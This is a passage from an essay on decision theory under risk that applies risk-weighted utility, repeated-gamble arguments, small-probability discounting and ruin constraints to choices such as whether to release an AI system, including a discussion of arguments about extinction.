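With *p*², the even gamble is about five times as bad as the rare-loss gamble, even though the rare-loss gamble's worst outcome is ten times worse. The rare-loss and rare-gain gambles are equally bad, so a developer using this function would be indifferent between a small chance of disaster and a small chance of a windfall.

This happens because squaring barely changes probabilities close to 1. The 99% chance of avoiding disaster becomes a weight of 98.01%, so the disaster's weight rises from 1% to 1.99%. In the even gamble, the bad outcome's weight rises from 50% to 75%. Raising *p* to the power *k* multiplies the weight on a very unlikely worst outcome by about *k*, so under *p*² a one-in-a-million catastrophe counts roughly as a two-in-a-million one. The smallest whole-number *k* that ranks the rare-loss gamble below the even gamble is 12.

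The function in the last column falls steeply just below certainty, so it gives the worst 1% of outcomes a weight of 10%. This makes the rare-loss gamble by far the worst of the three.

Combining a mild risk function with diminishing returns also helps. An agent with logarithmic utility, a stock of 100 and *r*(*p*) = *p*² would give up 7.9 to avoid the rare-loss gamble, 5.3 to avoid the even gamble and 1.0 to avoid the rare-gain gamble.

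REU does not automatically protect against ruin. With straight-line utility and *p*², a developer would accept the rare-loss gamble once the gain rose from 1 to a little over 2. With logarithmic utility and no risk weighting, the gain had to reach about 4.8. Anyone who adopts REU to avoid catastrophes must therefore deliberately choose the risk function's shape near certainty. Ordinary choices are a poor guide to that shape because they rarely involve tiny chances of enormous losses.

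### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

The most extreme risk function gives 0 to every probability below 1, so only the worst outcome counts. This rule, called maximin, is hard to defend because it ignores everything else. Under maximin, a 1% chance of −99 is as bad as a 50% chance of −99, even if the gambles are otherwise alike.

The choice between them should be easy, because the gamble with the 1% chance stochastically dominates the other. For every level of utility, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some levels a better one.

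Easwaran shows how to keep maximin's priority on the worst outcome without this defect. Buchak's risk function produces weights between 0 and 1, but Easwaran lets the weights rise to infinity as the probability approaches 1, as they do with *R*(*p*) = −log(1 − *p*). The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so the agent always prefers the option with the better worst outcome. If two options have the same worst outcome, the infinite parts cancel and the agent compares the rest using finite weights. Since every outcome has some positive weight, the rule respects stochastic dominance. It violates two of the axioms from which Buchak derives REU, while ordinary maximin violates six.

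This rule rejects the rare-loss gamble in favour of a sure 0, and would still do so if the chance of losing were one in a billion and the gain enormous. But often neither option is safe. Suppose that releasing an AI system carries a 1% chance of −99, waiting carries a 0.5% chance of −99, and both options yield +1 otherwise. Success is worth 100 more than the worst outcome, so releasing scores 100 × −log(0.01), or about 461, and waiting scores about 530.

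The comparison is now finite, and a large enough benefit from releasing could reverse it. The rule therefore doesn't forbid trading extinction risk against other goods if every available option includes some chance of human extinction and nothing worse. But if waiting had no chance of an outcome as bad as −99, the rule would favour waiting, however large the benefits it delayed. The choice could depend on a tiny probability that experts can't reliably distinguish from zero.

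### Is the rule rational?

The usual objection to REU is that it violates the sure-thing principle, which resembles independence. Under this principle, if two options have the same result when some event occurs, that result shouldn't affect which option an agent prefers. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that violating the principle can lead people to choose a strategy that has a worse outcome in every possible state of the world than another available strategy.

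This could happen to an AI developer with *r*(*p*) = *p*². Holding a new system back is certain to be worth 1. The system has an 89% chance of being ordinary, in which case releasing it is worth 1.005. It has an 11% chance of being exceptional, in which case releasing it has a 10-in-11 chance of being worth 2 and a 1-in-11 chance of being worth 0. A free test would show which kind it is.

Without the test, the release is worth about 0.995, so the developer holds the system back. If the test shows an ordinary system, releasing it is better than holding it back by 0.005. If the test shows an exceptional one, the release is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so releasing is better then too. The developer would therefore release the system after either test result, but holds it back if it doesn't test.

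Suppose the developer commits to holding back, then sees the test result and accepts a loss of 0.002 to reverse its decision. Whatever the result, it ends up 0.002 worse off than if it had released the system at the start. A developer that foresees this would accept a loss to avoid the free test, which is an alarming policy for safety testing.

Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, describes two replies. One is that an agent can't directly choose a sequence of acts. A developer that knows it would release after any test result can't choose to test and then hold back. The other is to be resolute, which means choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it. The best plan here, worth about 1.004, is to run the test and release the system only if it is ordinary, so a resolute developer has a reason to test. Buchak also argues that free information can be misleading, as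 Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) note in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*.

Resolution seems the best of these replies for an organisation, because a company or government can publish a release rule in advance and arrange for outsiders to enforce it. It is still uncomfortable, since a developer that finds its system is exceptional must keep its promise even though breaking it is now the better option under its own risk function.

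In a reply to Briggs and Pettigrew, Buchak maintains that agents who follow REU are rational, but accepts that her critics have identified some drawbacks. One, raised by Briggs, is that these agents lose a way to simplify decisions. Expected utility theory lets an agent ignore whatever two options have in common, whereas under REU she may have to consider everything that could happen to her.

Background risk can considerably weaken the case for refusing a gamble. With *p*² and linear utility, taking the rare-loss gamble is 0.99 worse than refusing it. If the agent also faces an unrelated coin toss for 100, the difference falls to about 0.5, because losing the gamble no longer always leads to one of her worst outcomes. Societies face many large risks besides AI, so a mild risk function may make them less cautious about a particular release than a calculation for that release alone would suggest.

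The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg use the same feature to question whether REU captures the Allais choices. Buchak intends outcomes to include everything the agent cares about. A million dollars isn't a complete outcome, because the winner's life could still go well or badly. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the rest of the agent's life then adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. With *p*², D was worth 1 and C 0.990 before this change. D is now worth 0.50 and C 0.54, so the agent prefers C and the Allais pattern disappears. Other risk functions and other assumptions about life might restore it, but the simple explanation depended on D being certain, and the agent's life remains uncertain whatever the prize.

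Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends the orthodox theory differently, by arguing that it can accommodate every preference that REU allows. As the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* explains, the method is to assign utilities to outcomes together with the acts that produce them. Losing 99 in a gamble that would probably have paid off is then a different outcome from losing 99 for certain. To reproduce the effect of *p*², the loss in the rare-loss gamble gets a utility of about −197 and the gain gets 0.99, so the gamble's expected utility is −0.99.

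Buchak objects that if every outcome belongs to only one act, almost any set of preferences can be made to look consistent. The post answers that the risk function determines how the utilities must change from one act to another. She also objects that an agent should value acts only as means to outcomes. The post replies that people reasonably care how an outcome comes about, and may think a death they cause is worse than the same death from another cause.

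This dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to refuse a gamble, because both accounts allow the refusal. They differ only over whether the agent's caution belongs in her utilities.

### When caution favours extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that giving worse outcomes extra weight can lead an agent to work less hard to prevent human extinction, because extinction may not be the worst outcome.

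He imagines a donor who can leave things as they are, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and the long futures last a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time. The last column shows the weights when *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5.

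| Future | Value | Probability now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. Donating to the Happy Future Fund gives the highest expected utility, adding about a billion units. With an exponent of 1.5 or more, the ranking reverses, and the Quiet End Foundation is best and the Happy Future Fund worst. An exponent of 1.5 isn't extreme. A birdwatcher with that attitude, who enjoys each new species equally, would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none as much as seeing about 35 for certain.

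The reversal comes much more from neglect of an unlikely best outcome than from special concern for the worst one. The risk function increases the weight on the miserable future by only half, but cuts the weight on the happy future by a factor of more than 300. So although the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, it gets only about a fifth as much weight.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but is more sensitive to other assumptions. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed, or if the miserable future is ten times less likely. If the miserable future were impossible, extinction would be the worst outcome, and preventing it would be the better choice under the same risk function. Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should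 hasten extinction. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject one of its moral assumptions, and remains agnostic himself. He also argues that people who aren't risk-averse should reach the same conclusion as those who are, out of respect for their attitudes. That argument depends on whose risk function should govern a choice that affects everyone.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that even a very risk-averse donor has better options. She could work against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or war. Whatever her attitude to risk, if the probability of a miserable future falls by a given amount, it is better for that probability to shift to happy or middling futures than to extinction.

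They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to cooperate, and the realistic alternatives include war, engineered diseases and rushing towards dangerous AI. Any of these might leave survivors in a much worse world, and advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone. Trying to avoid the miserable future by hastening extinction could therefore make that future more likely.

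Their last example concerns the decision rule itself. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on Earth and a neighbouring planet will both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both will become utopias, worth 100 each. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², this gamble is worth −2 on one planet, so an agent would rather end civilisation there, which is worth 0. If humanity waits before ending itself, there is an even chance that it will develop the technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting is worth −15.5 and immediate extinction is worth −2, so the agent chooses immediate extinction and gives up the chance to prevent the gamble on the other planet, even though it thinks the gamble unacceptable on either one. Waiting is worth less because it adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, that takes more weight from the best outcome than from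 the worst.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon REU. They also allow that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were the only options. Their practical objections are convincing but still don't show that a risk-averse agent must favour survival. If a developer thinks that its system might cause extinction, and that refusing to build it might leave humanity under a permanent and miserable dictatorship, it has to compare those two outcomes before it can tell which choice is cautious.

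## Repeated gambles and gambles taken once

Expected value is easiest to defend when someone takes the same kind of gamble repeatedly. An insurer that covers thousands of unrelated houses can forecast its claims closely from the average claim, and if it charges less than that average, it will almost certainly lose money eventually. A catastrophe that ends civilisation can happen only once, which raises the question of whether the average still matters for a gamble that risks one.

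### The long-run argument

The usual defence of choosing by expected value relies on the law of large numbers. If someone takes a gamble many times and the results are independent, meaning that one result carries no information about another, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. After enough rounds, a person who always picks the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly have a larger total than one who always picks the other.

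Copies of an AI system are not independent in this way. Suppose a developer deploys one system in 100 places, and each deployment is a rare-loss gamble. If all the copies share a flaw that shows itself everywhere or nowhere, the developer has a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of losing 9,900. Per deployment, that is still a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −99, so repetition has done nothing to steady the average. Partial dependence has a milder effect of the same kind. If any two deployments have a correlation of ρ and each has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the average over *n* deployments is

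$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, this never falls below about 3.1 for the rare-loss gamble, however many deployments there are.

The chooser must also survive the bad runs. If the loss is human extinction, nobody is left to take the next gamble, so there are no later gains to make up for it. The average must also be what the chooser cares about. A long series of AI releases can have a good average even if some of them kill people, who gain nothing from the later successes.

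Even when all these conditions hold, the argument gives no reason to accept a gamble with zero expected benefit. The table shows the results of taking independent rare-loss gambles.

| Number of gambles | Expected total | Standard deviation of the average | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of never meeting the loss | Chance of a total below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.95 | 9.95 | 99% | 1% |
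| 100 | 0 | 0.995 | 99.5 | 37% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0995 | 995 | practically 0 | 47% |

As the gamble is repeated, the average result per round approaches 0, but the likely totals spread further from 0. After 100 gambles, the chooser has a 37% chance of being ahead by 100, a 37% chance of being exactly even, and a 26% chance of being behind by 100 or more. With a favourable gamble, the expected total grows in proportion to the number of rounds and eventually exceeds the spread, which grows only with the square root of that number. With a fair gamble, the expected total stays at 0, so more rounds only add risk.

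### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. His offer looks sensible, because 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500, and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300.

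Samuelson replied that the colleague was making a mistake if he wanted to maximise expected utility. Suppose he has played 99 times and may now stop. If he dislikes a single bet, he should refuse the hundredth. That makes the 99th his last bet, so he should refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Samuelson proved that if a bet has lower expected utility than abstaining at every level of wealth within some range, then no sequence of such independent bets that keeps the person within that range can have a favourable expected utility.

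The condition matters because someone may refuse the bet at her present wealth but accept it once she is richer, and Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence might then be worth taking. It is also strange to refuse such a good bet at every level of wealth. A person with logarithmic utility would turn down a single toss only if she owned less than $200, and Rabin's argument shows that refusing small favourable bets over a wide range of wealth has absurd consequences.

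For fair bets, though, the condition always holds, because a risk-averse expected utility maximiser dislikes every fair gamble at every level of wealth. She should therefore refuse any series of them too. The colleague's own reasoning wouldn't justify taking the series either. If he stood to win or lose $100 on each of 100 tosses, he would be as likely to finish behind as ahead, with a 46% chance of each.

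Samuelson thought that "safety in numbers" holds when risks are divided. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles the range of its possible losses. If it also doubles the number of its owners, each owner's largest possible loss stays the same and becomes less likely. By this reasoning, the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2.

Dividing the rare-loss gamble into 100 independent pieces, each a hundredth of the size, cuts its standard deviation from 9.95 to about 1. An agent with logarithmic utility and a stock of 100 would then give up only about 0.005 to avoid it, compared with 3.6 for the undivided gamble. The divided gamble is almost harmless, but the agent still has no reason to take it. A staged release can reduce risk in this way if an early failure harms only the first few users, but it gives much less protection if the system could cause the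 whole disaster at any stage.

### Choices judged as one series

The colleague wanted to judge the bets together, and some philosophers think rational people should judge all their choices that way. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that, on common assumptions, a rational agent is guided by her attitude to whole courses of action. Someone who follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule would then choose roughly as expected utility theory recommends, because a long series of gambles is much less uncertain, relative to its size, than a single gamble. The agent could instead consider each choice separately, but Thoma thinks the rule would then no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

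Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run* tests a general version of this argument against both risk-weighted and ordinary expected utility. In his example, a $50 donation can either cure one person of blindness for certain or buy a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101. The gamble's expected number of cures is slightly higher, at 1.01, but a risk-averse donor may prefer the certain cure. If her utility is the square root of the number of cures, she prefers the certain cures unless she faces the choice more than 2,540 times, in which case she should gamble every time. With a somewhat more cautious logarithmic function, the threshold is 5,060 repetitions. With an exponential function, which makes her equally averse to a given gamble whatever she has already achieved, she prefers the certain cures however many times she faces the choice.

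Wilkinson states that an agent with the risk function *p*² needs only 11 repetitions to switch, but the correct number is around 320,000. After 11 rounds the gamble still has a 90% chance of having cured nobody, so by Buchak's formula it is worth about 1.1, while the safe option is worth 11. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case that risk aversion survives.

A choice that someone makes only once can still be part of a long series of different choices. Thoma speculates that many small, varied gambles would push an agent towards risk neutrality in much the same way, and Wilkinson's results largely support her. But the number of other gambles needed for this effect grows with the stakes. Even a moderately risk-averse agent should therefore refuse some sufficiently large gambles despite their higher expected value, however many other risky choices lie ahead. Wilkinson's examples of rare,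 momentous choices include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund the contraceptive pill. Releasing a potentially catastrophic AI system is clearly another such choice.

The long-run argument fails completely when the options have equal expected value. Wilkinson compares one unit of value for certain with a coin toss for two units or none, and finds that a risk-averse agent prefers the certain units however often the choice recurs. The same is true of the rare-loss gamble. With *p*² and straight-line utility, one gamble is worth −0.99, a hundred are worth about −52, or −0.52 each, and 10,000 are worth about −561, or −0.056 each. As the number of gambles grows, the value per gamble rises towards 0 without reaching it, but the total value keeps falling.

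Facing other risks also never makes a fair gamble attractive to a risk-averse agent, provided that the gamble is independent of those risks. Adding the gamble spreads out her overall prospects without changing their mean, which every risk-averse agent dislikes. A gamble that tends to pay off when other things go badly can be attractive, because it works as insurance.

Thoma's argument assumes that the agent is resolute and sticks to her overall plan. Wilkinson also considers an agent who predicts her later choices and does whatever is best given those predictions. This agent also tends towards risk neutrality early in a long series, so rejecting Thoma's assumption does little to defend risk aversion. The better defence is that the stakes may be very large or the expected values may be equal.

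### Gambles that multiply wealth

In the gambles so far, the amount at stake stays the same from round to round. Many real risks are proportional to what the chooser has. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an investor's wealth rises or falls by half. Her expected wealth never changes, since the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. But one gain and one loss together multiply her wealth by 0.75, which is a shrinkage of about 13% a round:

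$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.866$$

If the investor gets 50 heads and 50 tails in 100 rounds, her $100 million shrinks to about $57. She has roughly a 1-in-300 chance of finishing with more than she started with, and the huge fortunes in those rare cases keep the average at $100 million.

Gamblers deal with this problem by staking only a limited share of their wealth. The Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956, is to stake the share that gives the fastest long-run growth. On an even-money bet with a probability *p* of winning, that share is 2*p* − 1. According to Elm Wealth, an investor's website, the formula implicitly assumes logarithmic utility. A gambler with a 51% chance of winning should stake 2% of her wealth, but if the chance is 50%, the bet is fair and she should stake nothing. The same is true of any other fair gamble, because any stake would lower her typical growth.

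The physicist Ole Peters uses this reasoning to criticize economics. A process is ergodic, in his sense, if the average over time for one person equals the average across many people at a single time. The investor's wealth is not ergodic, because the average across a great many investors stays constant while almost every one of them goes broke. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that many puzzles in economics can be resolved by checking whether the two averages agree. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) contrasts Bernoulli's approach with this one, which drops utility and replaces the expectation with an average over time.

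When wealth multiplies, maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility. Ross (1999) points out that advocates of maximising growth are therefore in effect treating every other utility function as irrational. On an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly stake, which maximises long-run growth, is 20% of wealth. Someone with a γ of 2 would stake about 10%, accepting slower growth in return for smaller losses, and it's hard to see what mistake she has made. Ross adds that a very long horizon doesn't single out the logarithm, because the best long-horizon policies approach those for the whole family of functions with a constant γ.

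Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) make a similar objection to Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. In a post collected by Altmetric, one of the three describes Peters's approach as "faithful to only a narrow subset of preferences". A harsher critique, *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), interprets Peters as prescribing growth-rate maximisation and notes that he says gamblers know this rule as Kelly's criterion.

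The critics seem right that growth rates can't replace preferences. The coin toss does show that someone who keeps taking a gamble can be almost certain to end up poor even when the expected value stays constant, which is a good reason not to take such a gamble repeatedly. But if each round adds or removes a fixed amount, the average over time equals the expected value and the argument no longer favours refusal. The argument is also weak for a gamble taken once, because the chooser never experiences the long-run growth rate. She would need some other reason to adopt logarithmic utility.

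### Double or nothing with the Earth

The hardest test of risk neutrality comes from Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

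Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical only with caveats. He asked to assume that the two Earths wouldn't interact, since people from one might have settled the other anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that the odds were real. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Two years later, the judge who sentenced him described him as willing to stake the survival of all life on a coin toss. Cowen (2024) reproduced the remark in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

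Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds that number is 22% higher than at the start, but there is only a 0.12% chance that anyone is alive, in which case there are 1,024 Earths. An agent who maximises the expected number of Earths should play another round however many she has survived, and if she never stops she is certain to lose everything. Repetition is usually a reason to maximise expected value, but here it makes disaster almost certain for an agent who does.

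With even odds, the game has zero expected benefit, measured in Earths, because the expected number stays at one. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between keeping the Earth and taking a 1-in-1,024 chance of 1,024 Earths, so she may refuse, but her risk neutrality gives her no reason to. Anyone who thinks refusal is required must assume diminishing returns in Earths, give extra weight to bad outcomes, or adopt a separate rule against staking everything. Bankman-Fried's first caveat rules out only one source of diminishing returns, because a second inhabited planet might add less value than the first even if the two never interact.

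### Which defence a single choice removes

The common claim that averages are irrelevant to something that happens only once is right about one defence of expected value, which appeals to how well a developer would do over thousands of similar gambles. A developer that will take a single catastrophic gamble can't use that defence. If it says that the gains and losses in money or lives cancel out on average, it has described the odds, but it still needs another argument to show that it may act on that average.

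Expected utility theory doesn't depend on the long run in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes long-run arguments for the theory from representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation of it from axioms. The axioms apply to a single choice between two gambles, and none of them involves repetition. An agent who accepts them should maximise expected utility even if she will make only one choice in her life.

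But the theorems allow her to have diminishing returns in money or lives, so they can't show that she should be risk-neutral about either. Someone who wants a society to treat a 1% chance of 9,900 deaths as exactly as bad as 99 certain deaths has to defend that as an ethical claim about the value of lives. The claim doesn't follow from the law of large numbers or the axioms, though it could still be true of a choice made only once.

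### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Expected value has a different problem when a gamble offers a tiny probability of an enormous outcome. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, because each is twice as large as the one before and half as likely. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the player still has a one-half chance of winning only $2 and a three-quarters chance of winning at most $4.

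Long-run reasoning implies that the game is worth playing at any finite price. Samuelson used it against his colleague because, whatever the colleague paid per game, he would almost certainly come out ahead if he played long enough. But the number of games he would need rises very quickly with the price, and at $30 a game it is roughly a billion. Diminishing returns to money solve the original version, but the paradox reappears if the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility instead of dollars. Expected utility theory can rule that version out only if utility has an upper bound.

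Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. *st petersburg paradox* (2017), a post on a history blog, reports that the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below 0.01% as zero. With that threshold, only the first 13 prizes count, and the game is worth $13. The post also describes d'Alembert's view that no reasonable man would prefer a 1% chance of 99,000 coins to a 99% chance of 1,000. Both average 990 coins, so choosing the 1% chance has zero expected benefit, even though 1% is far above Buffon's threshold.

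In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends a modern version of the proposal. He argues that maximising expected utility can leave people needlessly poor and close to death, and that they should treat very small probabilities as zero however much utility is at stake.

The proposal stops people from trading everything for a tiny chance of paradise, but it also makes them ignore tiny chances of disaster. Suppose a release has a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing 19,999 and otherwise gains 1. Its expected value is 0, but a developer who applies Buffon's threshold treats the gain as certain and accepts, and would do so even if the loss were a million times larger. Over 100 such releases, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.5%, well above the threshold, so the developer's decision could depend on whether it considers the releases separately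 or together.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) raises a more basic problem with ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. Almost any outcome can be divided into many slightly different ones, each with a probability below the threshold. Ten happy years could unfold in countless ways, and someone who ignored each of them would treat an even chance of those years as worthless. The paper's repaired version of the rule ignores only the best and worst tails of the distribution, except to break ties.

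They use a story to show that every theory has an unpleasant implication. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them he has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. They call a theory reckless if it recommends exchanging any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a vast enough one, and timid if it recommends refusing one of the trades however large the prize. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Both expected utility and Buchak's rule are reckless unless utility has an upper bound, so ordinary risk weighting doesn't remove the problem.

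Discounting small probabilities and setting an upper bound on utility both lead to timidity, which Beckstead and Thomas think has serious drawbacks. In their example, a rescue has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is then changed to save 10,000 people in 99% of the cases where it would have worked and 999 in the remaining 1%, which seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and otherwise nobody is saved. A timid theory may have to rank this no higher than the original, or even below it, although each change seemed an improvement. Timid theories can also make the value of creating good lives here depend on how many exist in distant galaxies that nobody can affect.

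The same dilemma arises for bad outcomes. A reckless agent would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a chance, however small, of sufficiently many more. A reckless society deciding whether to permit AI would give up any finite benefit to remove a tiny chance of a large enough disaster. A timid agent would sometimes refuse a slightly higher probability of a bad outcome, even if the outcome became vastly less bad. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, because further years of misery don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

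The threshold may be impossible to repair. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either brings back the reckless verdicts or produces circular preferences. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) responds to such puzzles by treating decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge and that people can sometimes set aside without being irrational.

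That may be the best response to the devil's offers, but it doesn't help a developer facing the rare-loss gamble. The gamble's 1% chance of disaster is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and its loss of 99 is an ordinary number that every rule considered so far can handle.

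## Limits on the chance of ruin

Someone who owns 1,000 units can lose 99 and carry on, but someone who owns exactly 99 loses everything and can't take another gamble. A loss from which there is no recovery is called ruin. Some decision rules limit the chance of ruin instead of weighing it against the gains like any other loss.

### Ruin as an absorbing state

Mathematicians model ruin as an absorbing state, a condition that a process can enter but never leave. The standard example is a gambler who bets one unit at a time on a coin and must stop when her money runs out. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, calculates her chance of reaching a target of *N* units before that happens. Let *P*ᵢ be her chance of success when she has *i* units. A fair flip takes her to *i* − 1 or *i* + 1 with equal probability, so

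$$P_i = \tfrac{1}{2}P_{i-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{i+1}$$

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line. Since *P*ᵢ = 0 when *i* = 0 and *P*ᵢ = 1 when *i* is the target *N*, the line is *P*ᵢ = *i*/*N*.

A gambler with 100 units therefore goes broke before reaching *N* with probability 1 − 100/*N*. That is 50% for a target of 200, 90% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000, although her expected final stock is 100 in every case. A gambler with a larger reserve is less likely to go broke trying to win the same amount. In *Gambler's Ruin*, Meyer (2013) calculates that a player with $500 has a 5-in-6 chance of winning another $100 before going broke, while a player with $100 has only an even chance.

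Two of the running examples are this coin-flipping game with different stopping points. A gambler who starts with 99 units and stops once she is one unit ahead faces the rare-loss gamble, with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 99. A gambler who starts with one unit and plays until she has either 100 or nothing faces the rare-gain gamble.

If the gambler sets no target, she is in effect playing what LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* calls an "infinitely rich" adversary, and the game ends only if she reaches 0. Her chance of reaching *N* units before ruin is 100/*N*, which shrinks to zero as *N* grows, so ruin is certain, though it may take a very long time. Starting with 100 units, she has about a 0.2% chance of being broke within 1,000 flips and a 32% chance within 10,000, and the average wait is infinite. After any fixed number of flips, her expected stock is still 100.

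Zero expected benefit is the borderline case, and even a small edge can make ruin unlikely. A gambler who starts with 100 units and bets one unit per flip, with a 51% chance of winning each time, has only a 1.8% chance of ever going broke, because her winnings usually build up a reserve. But a reserve doesn't protect against a catastrophe that destroys everything at once, as in the double-or-nothing game with the Earth.

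### Safety-first, chance constraints and lexical priority

In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should choose whatever makes disaster least likely. If *W*ₐ is the result of option *a* and *d* is the level below which a result counts as a disaster, his safety-first rule is

$$\min_a \Pr(W_a < d)$$

Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, add the condition that expected final wealth must be at least the disaster level. The three running gambles show how much the choice of that level matters.

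| Disaster means losing more than | Even | Rare-loss | Rare-gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The rare-gain gamble is the worst of the three on the first line and one of the two best on the last. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) shows more generally that an investor who follows Roy's rule may or may not prefer positive skew, depending on the investment's term, its expected return and the disaster level.

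Roy used an upper bound on the probability of disaster, the variance divided by the squared distance from the mean to *d*. For a disaster level of −50, this bound is 99/2,500, or about 4%, for all three gambles, because it depends only on the mean and variance, which they share.

A chance constraint gives expected value a larger role. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that option *a* leads to ruin, *V*ₐ its value and α the highest acceptable probability. The rule is

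$$\max_a E[V_a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_a \le \alpha$$

This is the ruin constraint with expected value as the way to choose among the options that pass. Lexical priority for survival has no such limit. It ranks option *a* above option *b* when

$$p_a < p_b, \quad \text{or} \quad p_a = p_b \ \text{and} \ E[V_a] > E[V_b]$$

So expected value only breaks ties between options with the same chance of ruin, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words with the same first letter. Real options almost never have exactly equal chances of ruin, so in practice lexical priority amounts to Roy's rule with the disaster level set at ruin.

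Suppose a developer has a stock of 99, so that the bad outcome of the rare-loss gamble ruins it, and its alternative is a certain 0. Under a 1% limit, the gamble just passes. The developer is indifferent between the two options and would accept the gamble if the gain were slightly above 1. Under a 0.1% limit, the gamble fails, and it would still fail if the gain were a billion. Under Roy's rule or lexical priority, the developer would refuse the gamble whether the gain were 1 or a billion.

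These rules give clear answers to some questions that expected value leaves open, but they do so by ignoring information. Roy's rule is equivalent to maximising the expectation of a utility function that is 0 below the disaster level and 1 above it, so it treats barely escaping ruin as no worse than the best possible outcome. Samuelson warned that someone who maximises expected utility can't in general also maximise the probability of some gain.

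### Hard cases for a fixed limit

A limit of zero on the chance of ruin would forbid every option, because even leaving AI alone carries some chance of catastrophe. Even if the limit applied only to the risk that an option adds to the baseline, it would forbid any new laboratory or power plant with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe.

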